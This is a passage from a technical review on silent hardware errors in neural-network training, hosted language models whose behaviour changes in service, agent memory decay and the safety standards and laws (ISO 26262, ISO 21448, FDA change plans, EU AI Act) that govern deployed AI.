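AEGIS avoids much of this extra work by using calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, most large jobs discard intermediate results in the forward pass and compute them again in the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two sets of results. For matrix multiplications it uses checksums, which Ma and colleagues had found unreliable on their faulty servers. Rounding errors in BF16 can be larger than the error from a fault, so AEGIS adds up the results while they are still in the GPU's more precise 32-bit registers. When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS repeats the calculation when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

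| Method | What it checks | Extra training time | Scale of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Queries and keys computed twice, other results compared between GPUs | 1.65–6.76% | 6 GPUs, up to about 1 billion weights |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Size of the weight updates | About 1% (11–12% in Xia and colleagues' test) | 1 GPU, up to 1.3 billion weights |
| Lei and colleagues | Checksums, and calculations that training already repeats | 0.86% | About 10,000 GPUs |
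| *SDCs in the Wild* | Identical replays after an alarm | Under 0.01%, plus the replays | ByteDance's production cluster |

After ByteDance deployed AEGIS, other methods found only one more silent error in the jobs it covered. This suggests AEGIS misses few errors, although the other methods may miss the same ones.

### From a billion weights to trillions

The controlled experiments used models with 60 million to about eight billion weights, while the largest models now have trillions. Some findings probably carry over to that scale better than others.

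A single faulty GPU has less influence in a larger job. The worst server in Ma and colleagues' tests changed its own gradient by about 5%, an error that would nearly disappear when averaged with the gradients of 1,000 healthy servers. Averaging does not protect against extreme errors. In a job on about 10,000 GPUs described by Lei and colleagues, one fault made both the loss and the gradients spike. The curves returned to normal after the engineers removed the faulty GPU and restarted from a checkpoint.

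Averaging also happens too late to correct errors in the weights themselves. Many of the largest models contain experts, which are alternative blocks that each process only part of the text. Meta's 32 damaged weights were in a single expert. An error there affects only the text sent to that expert, so the overall loss may hardly change. The small models in the fault injection studies do not show how long such damage can go unnoticed.

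*LLM-PRISM* hints that silent errors may affect larger models more often. In FP16, the final perplexity changed in 11.0% of runs with the smaller model and 13.8% of runs with the larger one. But the study tested only two models, and the larger was less than three times the size of the smaller. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was. If so, a large model with a stable training method could be safer than a small one without it.

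The detectors also need testing at scale. Xia and colleagues chose a threshold that gave no false alarms in 200 fault-free steps, but this result is compatible with a false alarm in up to 1.5% of steps. A false alarm would only require repeating a step, but a job with thousands of GPUs makes far more comparisons per step than a job with six, so it has more chances of a false alarm.

The effect of silent errors on a finished model is the hardest to measure. Ma and colleagues could compare each model with a counterpart trained without faults because the models were small. To find out whether an undetected fault had made its largest model worse, a company would have to train the model again on healthy hardware, at the full cost of the original run.

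## Language models that change while in service, 2023 to 2026

A company that trains a large language model usually runs it on its own servers. Users reach the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send it text and receive answers. They see only the model's name and what it writes, so the company can change almost everything else without users seeing the change.

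The provider may update a model's weights or its system prompt, the instructions that the software places before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

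Even without retraining, a model can give different answers if the provider moves it to another type of chip, processes more requests at once, stores its weights in fewer bits, or updates the compiler (the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip). Using fewer bits also saves money, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that the cost of running large models gives providers a reason to serve a cheaper model than the one customers pay for. These effects are separate from changes in the outside world, which make even an unchanged model go out of date.

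### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

In 2023 many ChatGPT users complained that it was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of the two models behind ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the best-known result, from an early version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions asking whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

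All 500 numbers were prime, though, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and also tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence that it had lost ability.

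A later version of the paper used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers and added more tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, another arithmetic task | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Code that runs exactly as the model wrote it | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
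| The same code without the extra text around it | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it got about half of them right. The March version's 84.0% accuracy is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, but the choice of composite numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About 82% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that called only those numbers composite would score about 91%.

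In the code task, the June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its programs, although the prompt asked for code only. The marks stopped the code from running, so a company's software that ran it automatically would have broken. With the marks removed, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 in March, so its programming had, if anything, improved.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions side by side as dated snapshots, so the study compared two releases and does not show that a fixed version changed. The differences were much larger than random variation. Two runs of the same GPT-3.5 version disagreed on 2.8% to 7.0% of the questions in an opinion survey, while the March and June versions disagreed on 27%. Average scores can also hide changes. On a US medical exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

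### Testing hosted models every hour or every day

Running a full set of exam questions every hour is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper tests. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared the average log probability of each token in 24 consecutive samples with its average in the next 24:

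S = (1/n) × Σ |a_before − a_after|

The sum runs over all n tokens. The method raised an alarm if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A shift of 1.0 in log probability changes a probability by a factor of about 2.7, so small changes did not trigger it.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one every 14 months per endpoint. None was on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. When they asked some providers about earlier alarms, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

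Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a test that needs only the model's output. It uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied, so both appear from time to time even when the software is set to pick the most likely token. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

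The researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, using up to five prompts and three samples of each. If a prompt has two equally likely next tokens, its three samples all match 25% of the time, but this happens on all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000. Eight endpoints changed for at least four days.

One of the eight changes matches a public notice in the changelog of the provider Together AI. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so programs that kept using the old name received answers from the new model.

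Neither study measured whether the answers got better or worse, and neither test can distinguish a new model from a change of hardware. For open-weight models, an auditor can also run the original and compare its answers with the provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a comparison that can detect a provider secretly using a 4-bit version for part of its traffic. A dishonest provider could still try to recognise the test questions and answer those with the original model.

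### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate software faults. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and each type of chip needs its own optimisations.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Models | Share of requests | Duration |
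|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September, and up to 18 September on Amazon's platform |
| Wrong tokens in the output | TPU servers of Anthropic's own API | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 25 August to 28 August (Opus) or 2 September (Sonnet) |
| Compiler bug | TPUs | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | From 25 or 26 August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus 3) |

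The routing fault sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sent many more to those servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some people were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server. The fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

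The token fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer in English could contain a Thai greeting, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler bug had a longer history involving mismatched number formats. Claude's software calculates token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converts some steps to 32-bit numbers because the TPU handles them faster. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. As a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.401, which BF16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one step records the maximum as 0.401 and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 value reaches that maximum, the top token is dropped.

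Anthropic's engineers had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the workaround, which had also been hiding a different bug. Because of that bug, the compiler's fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The errors came and went depending on which operations ran before them and whether debugging tools were on. Faulty chips can also cause intermittent errors like these, but here the cause was software. Anthropic switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

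### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and releases changes to a small group of users first. The company gives several reasons why these checks failed. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the benchmarks did not show the problems that users saw. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the traffic change.

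A rough calculation shows how hard the routing fault was to measure. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of benchmark questions right and every misrouted answer is wrong. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, accuracy falls to 79.4%. Each of the two benchmark runs would need about 30,000 questions for that drop to be statistically significant under the test for comparing error rates in the section on outdated models. If 16% are misrouted, about 90 questions per run would be enough.

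These numbers apply only if benchmark requests are routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its production systems to catch this kind of error, and it developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

### Different answers at temperature zero

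Tests of hosted models are also noisy because the same prompt can give different answers even when nothing is broken. A language model gives each token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the software picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

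The scores themselves can vary because, as in training, rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and one token's score is the sum of 0.3, 100 and −100. If it adds 0.3 and 100 first, it rounds 100.3 to 100, and subtracting 100 leaves 0. If it adds 100 and −100 first, the result is 0.3. Another token with a score of 0.2 would therefore rank higher than this one only if the computer used the first order.

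Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that a model's answers to the same prompt vary mainly because of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which may finish in a different order each time. But in a test, a GPU repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

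With a large batch, each core can add up whole rows of numbers. With a small batch there are more cores than rows, so the software may split a row between cores and combine their partial sums. For four numbers, the calculation changes from ((a + b) + c) + d to (a + b) + (c + d). The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a user cannot control it.

The lab asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Such a difference can be harmless, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that early rounding differences in models that reason at length can lead to different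 chains of reasoning and affect accuracy.

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, or about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version with an average slowdown of 34%. In one test, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in the new mode. A provider would still need about a third more computing power to serve the same number of users, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging. Moving to another type of GPU or a new software version can still change the results.

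### Faulty chips that answer users

A chip with silent hardware errors affects a single model in training, but in inference it can give wrong results to thousands of users. Meta warns that such errors can also cause privacy and integrity policies to fail. For example, if a filter blocks posts that a classifier scores above 0.8, a faulty chip that turns a score of 0.93 into 0.13 would let the post through. Both scores are ordinary values, so a check for unusually large numbers would not detect the error. Meta does not describe an actual case of this.

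A benchmark would probably not detect the faulty chip either. If one server in 1,000 is faulty and all of its answers are wrong, an accuracy of 80% falls by only 0.08 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take almost two million questions per benchmark run, by the same calculation as for the routing fault.

Engineers could instead send the same request to two servers and compare the answers, but ordinary differences in batch size would cause many false alarms. This is a practical reason to make inference repeatable, at least for a sample of requests. Meta suggests recording the normal range of each neuron's output and looking for departures from it. Because this adds overhead, the company proposes doing it for only part of the traffic. It also proposes running a model's most sensitive layers on the most reliable hardware. Once engineers suspect a silent error, they cannot safely use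 the group of servers until they find the faulty one, and small errors can take a lot of debugging.

### Agents whose memory decays

A growing number of language models work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and may serve the same user for months. Many agents store notes between sessions, and their answers can get worse as the notes accumulate, even if the weights, chips and software stay the same.

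Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built the AgingBench benchmark to measure this. A program generates conversations in which a user mentions facts such as budgets, suppliers and appointments, some of which change later. The main tests had 50 sessions, and the agent answered questions at ten points between session 8 and session 50. The study covered ten memory systems and six scenarios, such as a research assistant and a project manager's records, in more than 400 runs.

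It separates four ways in which an agent's memory can fail:

- *Compression*: the agent shortens its notes and loses a detail that it needs later.
- *Interference*: the fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out, such as another client's budget.
- *Revision*: a fact has changed, and the agent gives an old version.
- *Maintenance*: an operator replaces the model that writes the notes, or moves the stored notes, and facts disappear.

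The table shows the losses for six of the memory systems, all using the model gpt-6-luna.

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory at session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | Changed facts answered with another version | Extra facts lost after a model change at session 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the full record) | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |
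| Summarize | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24% |
| Consolidating (keeps rewriting its notes) | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |
| Self-managed notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often return an old version of a fact or someone else's information. Systems that rewrite their notes keep up with changes better but lose facts that never changed. No system was best on all four measures, although SimpleMem came close with gpt-6-luna. With the weaker gpt-4o-mini, SimpleMem gave the wrong version of 43% of the changed facts.

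A better model improves only the steps that the model itself performs. Replacing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-6-luna cut the share of facts missing from self-managed notes from 76% to 9%, because the model writes those notes. With Naive RAG, accuracy on stored facts fell 37 points with both models, because neither model can use a passage that the search did not find.

Newer models can also be worse at keeping notes. With the Consolidating system, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 88% of the facts, while the older Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. Upgrading the model behind an agent can therefore damage a memory that worked well before.

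The study traced failures to their source by having the agent answer the same questions under three conditions. The agent first used its own memory and search, then a perfect search of its own notes, and finally the relevant passages from the original conversations. If its accuracy were 50%, 70% and 95%, better search would recover 20 points and better notes another 25. The last 5 points would be cases where the model had the right passage and still answered wrongly.

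As similar entries accumulated, the agents that searched the full record increasingly gave a plausible but wrong value, such as another person's budget, and rarely answered that they did not know. The prompt asked for the value alone, which probably made that answer less likely. Accuracy was even lower on tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to "my gym", than on direct questions. Most failed drafts looked complete, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information.

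## Safety standards and law, 2011 to 2026

Companies that put neural networks into cars or medical devices have to show that their products are safe. Until recently, this mostly meant gathering evidence before launch. Standards bodies and regulators have since added duties that last as long as a product is in use, although many are voluntary or have not yet taken effect.

### Random hardware failures in cars

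The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262, the main safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles, in 2011 and revised it in 2018. *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, from Model Engineering Solutions, defines the two kinds of failure that the standard deals with. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a software bug, and goes away only when someone corrects the design or the manufacturing process. A random hardware failure, such as a bit flip or a broken wire, happens at an unpredictable time but follows a probability distribution.

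Carmakers guard against systematic failures through careful development and testing, and against random ones with safety mechanisms such as error-correcting codes. Only random failures count towards the standard's numerical targets, according to Rajaram (2020).

Engineers first list what could go wrong, for instance that the car steers by itself at high speed. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the driving situation occurs and how well the driver could react. The result is a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. Texas Instruments (2020) gives these targets for the upper three levels:

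| Safety level | Dangerous random failures | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | at most 100 FIT | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| C | at most 100 FIT | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| D | at most 10 FIT | at least 99% | at least 90% |

If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, a little over an hour a day, the number of failures that 10 FIT (ten per billion hours) allows is

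10 × 10^−9 × 1,000,000 × 400 = 4 a year

At 100 FIT it would be 40. At 10 FIT, one car driven for 15 years has about a 1 in 17,000 chance of such a failure. The target applies to each hazard separately, so a car with several level D hazards could have a higher total failure rate and still comply. Not every such failure leads to a crash.

The two metrics in the table measure how well the safety mechanisms cover a chip's faults. The single-point fault metric is

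1 − (rate of uncovered faults that are dangerous on their own) / (rate of all safety-related faults)

A chip with a total fault rate of 2,000 FIT and 99% coverage would still have 20 FIT of uncovered faults. That is twice the limit for level D, so the chip would need 99.5% coverage. A simple chip with 100 FIT would meet the 10 FIT limit with 90% coverage but fail the 99% coverage requirement.

The latent fault metric concerns faults that do harm only in combination with another fault. Renesas, a maker of car chips, gives the example of a circuit that monitors the clock signal. If the monitor breaks, the car drives normally and nobody notices, but there will be no alarm if the clock later runs at the wrong speed.

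The 2018 revision treats the failure target as an average over the vehicle's operating life, as *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains. An average can hide wear. For example, a part with a failure rate of 2 FIT for ten years and 50 FIT for the next two averages 10 FIT, although its rate in those last two years is five times the 10 FIT target.

The calculation also requires knowing the chip's failure rate. In the data-centre studies by Mitra and colleagues, the median faulty processor returned 820,000 wrong results per billion hours. If faulty car chips returned wrong results at the same rate, about 12 of them in every million chips would use up the whole 10 FIT. This estimate is pessimistic because many of the wrong results would be harmless, but it shows how few undetected defects the target allows.

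### A car that works as built and is still wrong

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from "malfunctioning behavior". Its hardware targets exclude errors that a network makes when its hardware has not failed and its software works as built. For example, a camera network that has never seen an overturned lorry may classify one as open sky. A network that was good when new can also make such errors once changes in traffic have made it outdated.

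ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers hazards that arise without any fault in the system, a subject known as the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a white vehicle, that make a system behave dangerously. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. For known hazardous scenarios, they improve the system or limit where it may operate. They search for unknown ones through simulation and test drives until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

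Test drives alone cannot show that a very rare error is rare enough. If errors occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur less than once in 100 million hours, engineers would need 300 million hours of driving without one. That would take about 340 years with a hundred test cars driving day and night, or nine months with a million customers' cars each driven a little over an hour a day.

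Some dangerous scenarios will therefore first appear after the vehicle is sold. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers should plan before launch how they will collect information from the field, judge whether a newly discovered scenario is hazardous, and respond to it. The response could be a software update or a restriction on when drivers may use the function.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies these ideas to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a preliminary kind of standard that ISO can issue quickly. It covers road vehicles in series production, except mopeds, and addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

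According to the testing company UL Solutions, ISO/PAS 8800 covers training data, safety analysis and measures to take after deployment. It does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, though it notes that monitoring the car from outside can affect its safety.

Applying such a specification to software that changes constantly is difficult. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) studied this problem in a master's thesis on vehicle teams that release many small changes through automated testing, and described AI safety as a significant challenge for them. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a limit for declining accuracy that corresponds to the 10 FIT limit for hardware. Manufacturers choose their own criteria and have to justify them.

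### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer normally needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under that rule, retraining a model could require a new application each time.

In 2019 the FDA proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in advance. After a draft in 2023, it issued final recommendations in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and replaced them with a new version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) in August 2025. They are not legally binding. A plan has three parts:

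- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

If the FDA approves the plan together with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Suppose a company sells a hospital alert with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who have the condition. The plan might allow yearly retraining on new patients, provided each version reaches at least 80% sensitivity on a separate test set. Extending the alert to children would fall outside that plan and need its own review.

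The reliability of such a plan depends heavily on the number of test patients. With 100 sick patients, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a worse version could easily pass. With 1,000, the margin is about 2.5 points.

### Monitoring devices in hospitals

A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer makes to a device, but a hospital's patients, equipment and guidelines can change independently. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), FDA asked how companies and hospitals detect performance drift in practice, what should trigger a closer check, and how they respond when performance falls. It noted that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The request proposed no new rules.

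Existing records were of little help to the agency. The nonprofit patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) noted in August that the US has no central system for tracking how often medical AI tools give wrong outputs. In its survey of 124 people, mostly responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine per cent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and covers tools such as chatbots and software that writes up consultations, so it does not measure how often devices degrade, but the large share of unsure answers suggests that many hospitals cannot tell whether their AI tools are giving wrong outputs.

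That month the FDA also published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the regulatory consultant Lenz (2026) writes that the agency is considering accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, for instance through repeated benchmark tests and doctors who review a sample of the outputs. Under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but drift does not, because it involves no change to the design. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant to make this kind of trade in the past, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

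On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports weighing how independently a device acts against how much harm a wrong output could do, but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI is among the FDA's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

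The most concrete step came on 3 December 2026, when ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to build a monitoring system for AI devices, of which the FDA has authorised more than 1,600. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from devices in US hospitals, publish the results in an online tool and test some devices in its laboratory. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results will take well over a year. The participating hospitals will be volunteers and may monitor their devices better than most.

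### The EU AI Act after the changes of 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance through backups. Systems that keep learning need safeguards against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later training data. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written monitoring plan.

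Article 15 is broad enough to cover both worn hardware and outdated models, but it gives no numbers. Companies would have to rely on technical standards for these, and the standards were late, so the EU postponed the duties. The table shows the new dates set in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the original dates listed by the law firm Cooley.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
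| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment left Article 72's start date unchanged, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them take effect on the new dates, so it has no practical effect until then. Instead of imposing a standard form for monitoring plans, the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

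The AI Act largely excludes cars and leaves them to EU vehicle law, which is supposed to adopt requirements matching Articles 8 to 15. Those articles include accuracy and robustness but not the duty to monitor, which is in Article 72. The amendment moved factory machinery to a similar arrangement, but the requirements to be adopted for machinery include that duty.

The law also exempts high-risk systems from the new requirements if they are on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company can keep selling new units for years. Even without such design changes, systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

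This gives companies a reason to leave an old model as it is. A hospital alert sold in 2027 could become less accurate without coming under Article 15, while a company that replaced its model with a substantially redesigned one would have to meet every requirement. The AI Act weakens this incentive for systems that keep learning after their sale, because changes that the provider described in the original assessment do not require a new assessment. The FDA's change control plans work in a similar way.

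### Fixed systems or updated ones

The rules do not specify how much a safety-critical network should change after approval. Its maker can keep it fixed, with large margins to allow for wear and unexpected conditions, or monitor and update it regularly.

Much of the case for keeping a system fixed is that tests and years of safe use are evidence about one particular version, and each update weakens that evidence. A million cars drive about 33 million hours a month, so a fault-free month shows only that dangerous errors occur fewer than about 90 times per billion hours. A company that replaced the network every month could never show a rate of 10 FIT (10 failures per billion hours) from field data on any single version, but nine fault-free months on one version would be enough.

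Updates can also introduce new faults, such as the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. Guan and colleagues add that models can get worse at one task after developers tune them for another. Tests can miss such losses. If a rare disease accounts for 10 of 10,000 test cases and the new version misses all of them, overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, well within chance variation.

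A bad update may also affect every device at once, whereas random hardware failures are spread across cars and years. Even a reasonable correction can do this, as when Anthropic rewrote TPU code and exposed a hidden compiler bug. A system that is never updated avoids this problem, and its users can learn its weaknesses and work around them.

One argument for updating deployed models is that safety margins protect against hardware wear but do little when the conditions a model works in change. Running a chip's clock 10% slower protects it for years, but it doesn't help a model whose patients have changed, such as the veterans' risk model whose alerts became less reliable during the pandemic. A fixed system also keeps its known defects. Once a manufacturer learns that its cars misjudge a certain road layout, it is hard to justify leaving the error in place so that earlier test results still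 apply.

Supporters of updates can also partly answer the argument about evidence, because some earlier evidence still applies after a small change. Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives. If the two disagree on 2,000 of a million images, people need to check only those 2,000 to see which version is better. This does not reveal errors that both versions make, but a system that is never updated has those too.

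Which approach causes less harm depends heavily on how quickly someone notices a bad update. Suppose a model makes a million decisions a year, and its error rate rises by 1 in 10,000 each year as the world changes. Over five years, a fixed model would make 1,250 extra errors. Suppose that yearly retraining resets the error rate, but each update has a 5% chance of containing a fault that adds 50 errors per 10,000 decisions until someone removes it. The expected totals over five years are:

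| Approach | Extra errors in five years |
|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1,250 |
| Yearly updates, faults found after a month | about 330 |
| Yearly updates, faults found after a year | 1,250 |

If faults take a year to find, updating brings no benefit over five years. Updating would help if the model decayed faster or updates were safer. If the model hardly decays, updates might not be worthwhile even with good monitoring.

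In practice the two approaches overlap. A manufacturer can keep a version fixed between updates, release each new one to a few sites first and keep the old one as a fallback. It can also run the new version alongside the old one without acting on its outputs, which the FDA's discussion paper calls shadow deployment. The US change control plans also combine the two approaches, because they allow updates but require the tests to be specified in advance.

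### Wear and drift in different hands

The two sides of this dispute often have different problems in mind. Chip engineers usually manage wear through margins and lifetime tests, while machine-learning teams manage drift by monitoring and retraining. The rules are mostly divided the same way. ISO 26262 sets precise targets for random hardware failures, and ISO 21448 covers hazards in systems that work as intended. The FDA's request for comment lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure as reasons for drift, but not ageing processors.

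Lifetime tests depend on assumptions about use that another team may change. If a chip runs at 55 °C, the 1,000-hour test at 125 °C described earlier represents far more than the 6,000 hours a private car runs in 15 years. At 85 °C, it represents only about 9,800 hours, which a robotaxi driving 16 hours a day would reach in 20 months. If the machine-learning team installs a larger network, the chip may run hotter than the hardware team planned for. When Tesla's memory chips wore out, the company and the regulator had a related disagreement about how long a part that supports safety functions should last.

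Engineers can also mistake chip wear for an outdated model. If timing errors reduce a network's accuracy by two percentage points on one group of old devices, for example, the machine-learning team might suspect that the data have changed and retrain the model on healthy servers. The new version would then make the same kinds of errors on the worn chips.

A simple check can often distinguish hardware problems from changes in the data. The manufacturer stores a few hundred inputs on the device, together with the exact outputs a healthy chip gave for them. If the device later gives different outputs with the same software, the hardware or its operating conditions are at fault. If the outputs match but accuracy in use has fallen, the inputs the device receives or their correct answers have probably changed. The check misses intermittent faults unless it runs at the temperatures and voltages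 of normal use. It also requires software that always adds numbers in the same order.

Some remedies for hardware ageing change the software. The method of Salamin and colleagues protects an ageing chip by loading a version of the network that uses shorter numbers. The hardware team may treat this as maintenance, while a regulator may treat it as a new version that needs testing. A company could include the versions for each stage of wear in its original change plan and test them all before launch.

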